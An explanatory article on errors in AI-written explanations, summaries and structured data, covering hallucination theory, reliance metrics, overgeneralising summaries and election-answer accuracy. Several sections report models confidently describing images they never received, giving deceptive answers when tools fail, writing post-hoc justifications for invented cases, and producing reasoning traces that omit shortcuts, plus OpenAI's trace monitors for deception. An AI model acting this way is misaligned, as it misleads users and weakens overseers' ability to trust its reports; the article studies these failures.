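# Unnoticed errors in AI-written explanations, summaries, structured data and interfaces

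## Kinds of output, kinds of error, and what a reader's participation means

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. People use LLMs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to explain things, condense documents, fill in records, organise questions and build charts or small web pages. The output usually looks finished whether or not it is right. A reader who doesn't notice an error can carry it into whatever they do next. Researchers who study such errors ask how the output came to be wrong and what the reader did or didn't do.

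In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise *Rhyme and reason* (2018), a research paper by Illingworth and Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper contains no such finding. It reports on workshops with two British community groups whose members wrote poems about environmental change. Illingworth and Jack interpreted the poems to learn what the writers knew and thought, and did not test anybody's memory.

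The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019. But it had the confident tone of an abstract, and Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". Only someone who already knew the paper could have spotted the error from the summary alone.

### How a language model writes

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how it generates an answer. The model takes in the user's request, any documents that came with it and the answer so far, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A separate rule then picks either the most likely token or a random one, with more likely tokens having a higher chance of being picked. The new token is added to the answer, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

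Developers adjust those probabilities beforehand by training the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of answers. A product built around an LLM can also run a search or a calculation and feed the result back into the sequence. Lin counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception because the phrase describes how the bare model is trained but not what the whole system can do. But the model still produces each word by selecting from probable continuations, and a probable sentence may be false.

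The theoretical paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. The grammar and vocabulary are correct and the event is plausible, but nothing in the wording shows whether the lunch took place.

Language models almost never misspell a word, yet they produce plausible falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because spelling follows patterns and many facts do not. A person's birthday can't be inferred from the rest of the text, so a model that did not learn it in training can only guess a date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all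 wrong.

They also prove a bound. Suppose the model has to sort statements into valid and invalid, and half the statements are true while the other half are random errors. Then, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact inequality subtracts two corrections from the right-hand side. One is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A model with no information about a set of birthdays has an error rate near one half when sorting right dates from wrong ones, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays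 wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to another source of error in the rating stage, where people prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but a reader of smooth prose does not see those signals.

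Outright invention has become rarer. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and rarely got a fabricated reference. Hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not disappeared. Illingworth reports that invented references have more or less stopped, and that the usual fault is now a summary that claims more than its source.

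Even when models make fewer errors, people can still miss the ones that remain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals stopped only a fraction of them, even though a reference is about the easiest thing in a paper to check, since one search usually shows whether the work exists.

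### Five kinds of output

The poetry paper could give rise to every kind of output that matters for this subject.

- An explanation gives reasons for an answer or tells a reader how something works. A student might ask why Illingworth and Jack interpreted the poems instead of counting words in them.
- A summary restates a longer text in fewer words, as Claude's did.
- A structured output has a fixed form that software can read, such as a table row with the paper's year, method and number of participants.
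- A framework is a set of categories, criteria or steps for organising a question. Asked how to engage communities that science communication tends to miss, a model might propose four "levels of participation" and sort the workshops into them.
- A generated interface is a chart, dashboard or interactive page that a model builds on request, for instance a bar chart of attendance with a button for each city.

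Explanations, summaries, structured data and interfaces differ in how much of the model's work a reader can see. An explanation at least includes its reasons, which a reader can dispute. A bar chart shows heights and colours, but the decisions about what to count are in code that few users open.

### Four ways of being wrong

"Wrong" covers several different faults, and each needs a different check.

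| Error | Example, in output about the poetry paper | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The paper came out in 2019. (It came out in 2018.) | Look up the fact |
| Unsupported by the source | A summary includes the remark that rhymed lines are easier to remember. (Perhaps they are, but the paper has no evidence on it.) | Search the paper for the claim |
| Incomplete | The workshops took place with a group in Manchester. (A second group met in Bristol.) | Read the whole paper |
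| Correct in form, wrong in content | A record lists 15 non-expert participants for Borderlands, the Bristol group. (Borderlands had 11; 15 is the Manchester figure.) | Compare the field with the passage it came from |

A sentence can be false, unsupported by its source, or both. The 27% claim is a false description of the paper, and nothing in the paper supports it. The remark about rhyme may well be true, so a fact-checker with a good encyclopaedia would pass it even though the source doesn't support it. Someone who compared a summary only with its source would miss any mistake the summary repeated from the source.

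Omissions are harder to spot because there is no suspicious sentence to look at. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, therefore scores AI-written medical conclusions on both factual precision, which falls when a conclusion contains wrong or unsupported claims, and factual recall, which falls when it leaves out key facts. Their harmonic mean, F1, is the combined score, so a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on the other. A conclusion that makes only true statements but covers four of ten key facts has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. In one of the benchmark's set-ups, the best system scored 0.337.

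The Borderlands record shows a trap specific to structured output. The field exists and its value is a whole number, so a program that checks the record's schema validity (whether it has the required form) will accept it.

### What taking part consists of

Whether any of these errors survives depends partly on the reader's own work on the output, or cognitive participation. It comes down to four acts:

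1. Expecting: forming some idea of what a right answer would look like.
2. Following: tracing how the output gets from its grounds to its conclusion.
3. Comparing: setting the output against evidence outside it, such as the source, a calculation or something the reader already knows.
4. Deciding: accepting, correcting or rejecting the output for a reason the reader could give.

Illingworth knew that the study was qualitative, so any percentage about memory immediately looked wrong. A reader who didn't know the study could have reached the same conclusion more slowly, by asking how poems about the environment would produce a memory score or by searching the paper for "27".

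Time spent reading a summary and care over its wording are poor evidence of participation. Someone preparing a talk, for example, might want one slide on poetry and science. They read the summary twice, fix a comma, trim a sentence to fit the slide and rehearse it aloud, and they could recite the figure from memory. But they had no prior idea of the result, didn't trace the reasoning or open a source, and never considered whether to believe the sentence.

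Datta and Dickerson (2023), in *Who's Thinking?*, gave an early argument for measuring this. They pointed out that thinking is a form of labour and that people try to do less of it. For example, most of us tick "agree" on a user agreement without engaging with its terms. They asked how closely a person will review an LLM-written email before sending it, and what happens once every email is LLM-written. They argued by analogy with earlier research on explanations of AI decisions, because studies of LLM users were still scarce.

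Nobody could perform all four acts on everything a model produces, and a person who tried would save little time by using the model. Handing over a task while still judging the result is called cognitive offloading, and it is often sensible. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning.

### Agreement, recovery and accuracy

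Experimenters cannot directly observe someone forming an expectation, but they can count how people respond to right and wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. The agreement rate, A, is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. The error recovery rate, R, is how often they give the right answer when the AI's is wrong.

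If the AI is right with probability a, the accuracy of the person using it follows directly:

accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × R

The first term is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person agrees, and the second is the share in which the AI is wrong and the person recovers the right answer. With a = 0.6, A = 0.9 and R = 0.4, the terms are 0.54 and 0.16, so the person's accuracy is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the AI alone. Someone who accepts everything has A = 1 and R = 0 and is exactly as accurate as the AI, so a high agreement rate is not enough to distinguish a careful reader from one who accepts everything.

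Accuracy alone cannot show this either, because the same gain can come from taking more of the correct advice or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes. Cohen and colleagues' data contain an example. They gave people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right on six. One group saw only the AI's answer and had A = 62.5% and R = 27.5%. Another also saw the probability the AI assigned to each option and had A = 55.0% and R = 35.0%. The formula gives 48.5% and 47.0%, which match the reported accuracies. The two groups' final scores are similar, even though the second group recovered from more of the AI's errors and rejected more of its correct answers.

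An overall rate of following the AI, whether its answers are right or wrong, is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they override and correct every wrong answer, but 33.3% if they override only right answers.

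A and R also have limits. With more than two options, a person may reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one, so 1 − R overstates overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output. Agreement can also be coincidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that a person who would have given the AI's answer anyway has not relied on it. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 had people answer, then see the AI's advice and revise. This design isolates the effect of the advice, but it also forces participants to form an expectation, which readers outside a laboratory may never do.

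Measured recovery, R, ranged from 16.2% to 47.5% across Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles and LSAT questions, depending on the task and on what people saw beside the AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better outcome for people who used an AI assistant's recommendations to check the requirements for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party that never responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone.

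The formula also shows why missed errors become harder to detect in test scores as models improve. R is multiplied by 1 − a, so it affects accuracy less as a rises. Raising R from 0 to 0.4 adds 16 percentage points to accuracy when the AI is right 60% of the time, but only two when it is right 95% of the time. In a thousand answers from the better model, that two-point gain means thirty wrong answers get through instead of fifty.

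## How explanations go wrong

An explanation can be wrong in its answer, in its reasons or in its account of where the answer came from. One small physics problem can show all three. Someone drops a stone from a bridge, sees it hit the water two seconds later and asks a model how high the bridge is. Ignoring air resistance, gravity adds about 10 metres per second to the stone's speed every second. The stone starts at rest and ends at 20 metres per second, so its average speed is 10 and it falls 20 metres:

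distance = ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 metres

### One problem, three failures

Suppose a model writes that a stone dropped from a bridge reaches 20 metres per second after two seconds, that distance is speed times time, and that the bridge is therefore 40 metres high. The answer is wrong, but the justification is plausible because the speed is correct and the formula is familiar. The model made the mistake of using the final speed in a formula that needs the average speed.

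An explanation can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how far a dropped stone falls in two seconds, and it writes that gravity is 10 metres per second, so the stone falls 20 metres. The distance is correct, but the model has mistaken the rate at which the stone speeds up for the speed at which it falls. The same method gives 30 metres for a three-second fall, when the true distance is 45.

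An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect what actually led the model to its answer, is harder to notice. Suppose the user mentions that a guidebook lists the bridge at 20 metres, and the model replies with the correct derivation. If the model would have found some way to reach 25 metres had the guidebook listed 25, then the guidebook determined the answer and the derivation is unfaithful. A physicist could check every line and find no mistake. To expose the guidebook's influence, someone would have to change its figure and ask again.

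How much each failure matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs the height of this bridge isn't harmed by a bad or unfaithful reason. A student who learns the bad reason will get the next problem wrong. Anyone who reads the derivation as proof that the model can do physics may trust its answer for a bridge that isn't in the guidebook.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers from several anonymised models over three rounds of tasks. The raters often conflated correctness with relevance, consistency and grounding in sources. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

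### Where the mistakes come from

An early mistake can spread because a model builds on what it has already written. If it gets a height wrong and writes "40 metres", it may go on to say that a 30-metre rope won't reach the water and that the user should buy a longer one. That advice follows logically from the wrong height. Such mistakes are more likely in long answers. If each of twenty steps independently had a 98% chance of being right, all twenty would be right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

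The calculation is too pessimistic for models that can go back and correct a step. Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, these models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

A model that gives its answer first cannot use its explanation to work out that answer. After "40 metres, because", it is much more likely to argue for 40 metres than to retract it. This produces a post-hoc explanation, one written to justify an answer already given. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases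 such as Westlaw and LexisNexis had it, which made the error more convincing.

Sometimes the mistake is in the question. A user might ask why the heavier of two stones lands first in a vacuum. They land together, but a model can easily answer that gravity pulls harder on the heavier stone. That answer is true and seems to explain something that doesn't happen. The heavier stone needs a proportionally stronger pull to speed up at the same rate. OpenAI tested GPT-5's thinking version on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that includes underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable ones. The model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

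Training and testing can also reward a complete-looking answer over "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues argued. OpenAI tested two models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer about half the questions. Ranking them only by right answers would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

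OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that length can also raise scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against lists of criteria, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. For the version of the test aimed at clinicians, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers the score of GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 3,818 characters, from 57.2 to 51.8.

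OpenAI describes a similar danger in training. If a fallible grader gives a high reward to an answer that only looks successful, a model may learn to be overconfident even when its internal reasoning shows uncertainty.

### Answers about missing images

This overconfidence is clearest in tests where researchers remove something the model needs. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked its models the questions anyway. The only honest answer was that there was no chart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking switched on.

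OpenAI attributes the improvement to training GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including questions with key content removed, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with a broken browsing tool, the rate of deceptive answers also fell, from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even if there was no intention to mislead.

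The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, separates questions with strict rules for the answer's format from questions with lenient rules.

| Model | When OpenAI reported it | Missing-image rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | August 2025 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 34.3% strict, 34.1% lenient |
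| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 88.8% strict, 54% lenient |

OpenAI says that an instruction such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to mention a missing image, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction. This can explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by about 20 percentage points under lenient rules. The change from 9% to 34% is harder to interpret because in August OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive, whereas in December it described the measure as whether the model attempted an answer.

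The strict-format result matters for anyone who uses a model to fill in a form. If a field accepts only whole numbers, the model will enter one even when the source has no value to read.

OpenAI ran a related test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It gave the model tasks that would normally need a web search, but no working search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem 10 times as often as Astra did.

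Models from companies other than OpenAI have this problem too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions that are common in AI testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

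The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without providing an image. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its most common findings included a dangerous type of heart attack and melanoma, a skin cancer. If someone's photo of a mole failed to upload, they could receive a melanoma diagnosis with nothing in the text to show that the model hadn't received the photo.

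More surprisingly, many of the answers were right. The researchers ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage-score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that gets 80% right with images and 60% without has a mirage-score of 75%. The models' actual scores averaged 70–80%. The score includes lucky guesses, which can account for a fair share of it on multiple-choice questions, so it overstates how much the models worked out from the text. But luck can't explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told it that it had no image and asked it to guess. The model made better use of clues in the wording when it wrote as though it could see a picture.

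An explanation can give wrong reasons for a right answer. For example, a model may correctly choose pneumonia because the question mentions a fever, but justify the choice by describing a shadow on an X-ray that nobody supplied.

### Can a model explain its own answer?

Sarkar argues that text of this kind is never an explanation of the model's output, even when it happens to be true. The argument runs as follows:

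1. In most research on explainable AI, an explanation of an output represents some part of the process that produced it. Established methods do this by, for example, measuring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction.
2. When a user asks a model to explain an output O, the model runs again and produces an explanation E, which is one more series of predicted tokens.
3. To represent the process behind O, E would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the model's parameters or its activations (the intermediate values it computed on the way to O).
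4. The model can't consult those facts while it writes E.
5. Therefore E can't reflect the process behind O.

Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The request may change or even improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they appear to explain.

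The argument depends on the fourth premise, which is too strong. In the transformer design behind today's LLMs, the model can use intermediate values from earlier tokens, including the tokens of O, when it computes each new token. Some information about how the model reached O is therefore available while it writes E. The model may still report that information inaccurately, and Sarkar cites experiments in which models systematically misrepresented the real reasons for their predictions. The safer conclusion is that nothing guarantees a match between E and the process behind O, and that experiments are needed to determine whether they match in a given case.

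One might also reply that most readers want to know how high the bridge is, not what happened inside the model. The derivation with ½ × 10 × 2² is good evidence of the height, however the model produced it, because anyone can check each step against physics.

Sarkar says that when a model writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does helps users much more than explaining how the model came up with it. People explain their own behaviour without mentioning neurons, and those explanations are useful too. Sarkar proposes keeping the text but changing its label. A chatbot asked to explain itself would say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

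This defence works only as far as the reader can check the text. A reader can test a derivation with little more than the derivation itself, but has to open Westlaw to test the claim that a case is there. Even when readers can check an explanation, they may not use it to catch errors.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Sarkar's argument concerns explanations that follow an answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and feeds into it, so it is better evidence of how the model reached that answer. But the model also computes the answer from the question itself, so a clue in the question can affect the answer without any sign of that effect in the trace.

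Asadi and colleagues found this in the traces their models wrote without images. The models often didn't mention the shortcuts they were using and instead described a picture from which the chosen answer would follow. The researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and those the same models wrote when given the image.

A small text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote visual reasoning that was sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The result shows that the test is full of textual clues, not that X-rays are unnecessary. It also means that a convincing description of an X-ray is no evidence that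 the model used the image.

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but doesn't show that the model ignores an image it does have. To address this gap, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to each question with and without the image, and uses the comparison to label the with-image answer as mirage-like or not. The label is a proxy, since nobody can tell from an answer alone what it was based on. The paper then tests whether the label can be predicted from the model's internal values, which a reader of the trace cannot see.

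Traces can also err in the opposite direction, by citing an influence that made no difference to the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave the model a hint and checked whether its final answer shifted. In many of the cases OpenAI inspected by hand, the trace mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, but the grader found no bias in the answer. OpenAI suspects that the hint influenced the reasoning without changing the result, but couldn't rule out that the model was overstating its use of the hint.

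Traces are still useful. Across 13 OpenAI evaluations, a second model looking for safety-relevant behaviour did substantially better when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions and final answers. There was also little sign that GPT-5.4 could control its traces. When OpenAI told it to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long. That low rate is reassuring, but it may not hold for newer models, since GPT-6 Astra has more control over its traces than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

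OpenAI also uses traces to estimate how often its models mislead people in ordinary use. Its monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses in real traffic as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The category includes invented facts and final answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them. Such a monitor is good at catching a model that writes "I'm not certain" in its trace and then drops the doubt from its answer, but it is much less likely to catch a shortcut that the trace leaves out.

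### Error rates on voting questions

Tests that use missing images or planted hints are artificial. One of the most recent large tests of ordinary questions concerns the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took questions about 63 close races from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

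In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

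Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's November report on the test. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to register.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through that interface against those on the web and found them comparable. This answers the objection if the check was sound, but the nonprofit did it internally. The objection applies only to Claude and doesn't affect the rates for Copilot and ChatGPT.

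Other tests give very different figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a Forum AI study of four chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. OpenAI, by contrast, put GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including current events, when the model could browse the web.

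Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's hallucination rate is the share of individual claims that contain an error, while the election studies measure the share of whole answers that do. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about one in ten answers containing ten claims will include a mistake.

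## What summaries leave out, widen or invent

To mark the voting answers, researchers had to know the election rules. A summary should be easier to check, because it restates a particular text and anyone who has that text can compare the two. The comparison can turn up four kinds of error:

- An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know.
- An overgeneralisation makes a claim broader than the source does.
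- Changed framing keeps the facts but makes them sound better or worse.
- An invention adds something the source doesn't contain, like the 27% in Claude's summary of the poetry paper.

### Four summaries of one study

Suppose the abstract of an imaginary study reads:

> We randomly assigned 84 adults aged 60 to 75 with mild insomnia either to take a 30-minute walk every evening for six weeks or not to. Walkers fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on average. The two groups' ratings of their sleep did not differ. Eleven of the 42 walkers dropped out, five of them with knee pain.

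Each of these summaries contains a different error.

| Error | Summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | In a six-week trial, adults aged 60 to 75 with mild insomnia fell asleep 9 minutes sooner if they took evening walks. | The knee pain and the unchanged sleep ratings are missing |
| Overgeneralisation | Evening walks help people fall asleep faster. | A result for 84 older adults has become a fact about everyone |
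| Changed framing | Good news for poor sleepers: walkers nodded off a full 9 minutes sooner, and three in four kept going to the end. | The numbers are right, but a high dropout rate sounds like a success |
| Invention | Walkers also slept 40 minutes longer each night. | The abstract has nothing on length of sleep |

The errors overlap. The second summary is too broad because it omits the participants' ages, their insomnia and the six weeks, and the third sounds cheerful partly because it omits the knee pain.

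Omissions are the hardest of these errors to notice, because everything in the first summary is true. A reader can catch the invented 40 minutes by searching the source for "40", but would have to read the source, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary, to discover that the knee pain is missing.

Every summary leaves things out, so the reader also has to decide what matters. Knee pain reported in a study is a detail to one reader and the most important fact to another who has arthritis. Someone who knows how researchers report trials might notice that the summary doesn't mention side effects or dropouts and look for them, but only because they expected to see some.

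Models that rarely invent information still leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with those of experts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers. Both left out information that the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so slightly more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

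The models also tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model would be a poor way to find what the first had missed. But the experts' answers weren't complete either. In 62 instances GPT-5 added information that the experts hadn't given, and none of it was invented.

### From "was effective" to "is effective"

The largest test of overgeneralisation is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: four from OpenAI, three versions of Claude, two of LLaMA and one from DeepSeek. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The full articles account for 600 of the summaries.

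Two coders looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

1. A result about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category, with no "many" or "75%" to limit it. Linguists call such a statement a generic.
2. The past tense becomes the present.
3. A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

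"Was effective" describes what happened to the people in a trial, while "is effective" predicts what will happen to future patients. The trial supports that prediction only if those patients resemble the participants and take a similar dose, and if the benefit lasts beyond 26 weeks. These assumptions may be reasonable, but readers can't tell from the summary that it depends on them.

Generics are also vague about how many cases they cover. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), found that laypeople, scientists and LLMs differ in how they interpret scientific generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

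Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion by these criteria. The table shows how many of the summaries did when the request was plain and when it told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
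| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Subtracting the abstracts' 20% from each model's rate gives its rate of overgeneralisation. For the last three models, this ranged from 26% (DeepSeek, plain request) to 73% (LLaMA, request for accuracy). None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate before subtraction was 40%, twice the abstracts' rate.

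Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse overall, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90. The result was only just significant, with a p-value of 0.02 against the study's threshold of 0.025. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking for accuracy lowered the odds.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. They didn't test this. Length is another possible explanation, because the coders marked a summary as broad if it contained even one broad conclusion. A prompt that produced longer summaries would therefore raise the rate of broad summaries by itself.

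The researchers also compared the 100 full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds ratio for broader claims in these models' summaries, compared with the experts', was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

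The figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that the models' summaries were about five times as likely to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). If 20% of human summaries contained a broad conclusion, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a probability of 55%, which is less than three times 20%. The comparison also left out Claude, the best performer on abstracts, and compared the models with specialists. The authors accept that university press offices, for example, might exaggerate more.

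### Causes and criticism

Peters and Chin-Yee propose several causes. Scientists often generalise beyond their own evidence, and models trained on their papers may learn to do the same. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee gives the example of experts who draw conclusions about all people from Western samples. The people who rate answers during later training may also prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. New training can also disrupt skills a model already had.

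The authors did not test any of these explanations. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most other new models. They think this fits the idea that tuning for helpfulness causes overgeneralisation, but one model is weak evidence.

It also complicates their finding that newer models tended to do worse. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2 (89% against 51%), and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest of the three OpenAI models, did better than the other two, at 41%.

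In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but takes its conclusions "with a grain of salt" and notes its very specific definition of overgeneralisation. The definition matters because the coders judged the form of a sentence, not its truth. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation under the study's definition, though many scientists would write the same sentence.

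Peters and Chin-Yee say they didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. They judged summaries by their fidelity to the original, which is a fair standard when a user asks only for a summary. But their percentages measure how often models widened a claim, not how often they misled anyone. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, an outside expert says a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results, since the study tried only three.

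### Summaries by 2026 models

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on material that included science papers, news and European Union law. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked it against the others, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

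The raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

The researchers also commissioned new human summaries, in case the models had seen the original ones in training. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew.

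Readers who judge a summary by how smoothly it reads would therefore tend to overrate the models. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why earlier studies, which asked people only which summary they preferred, found models as good as or better than human writers.

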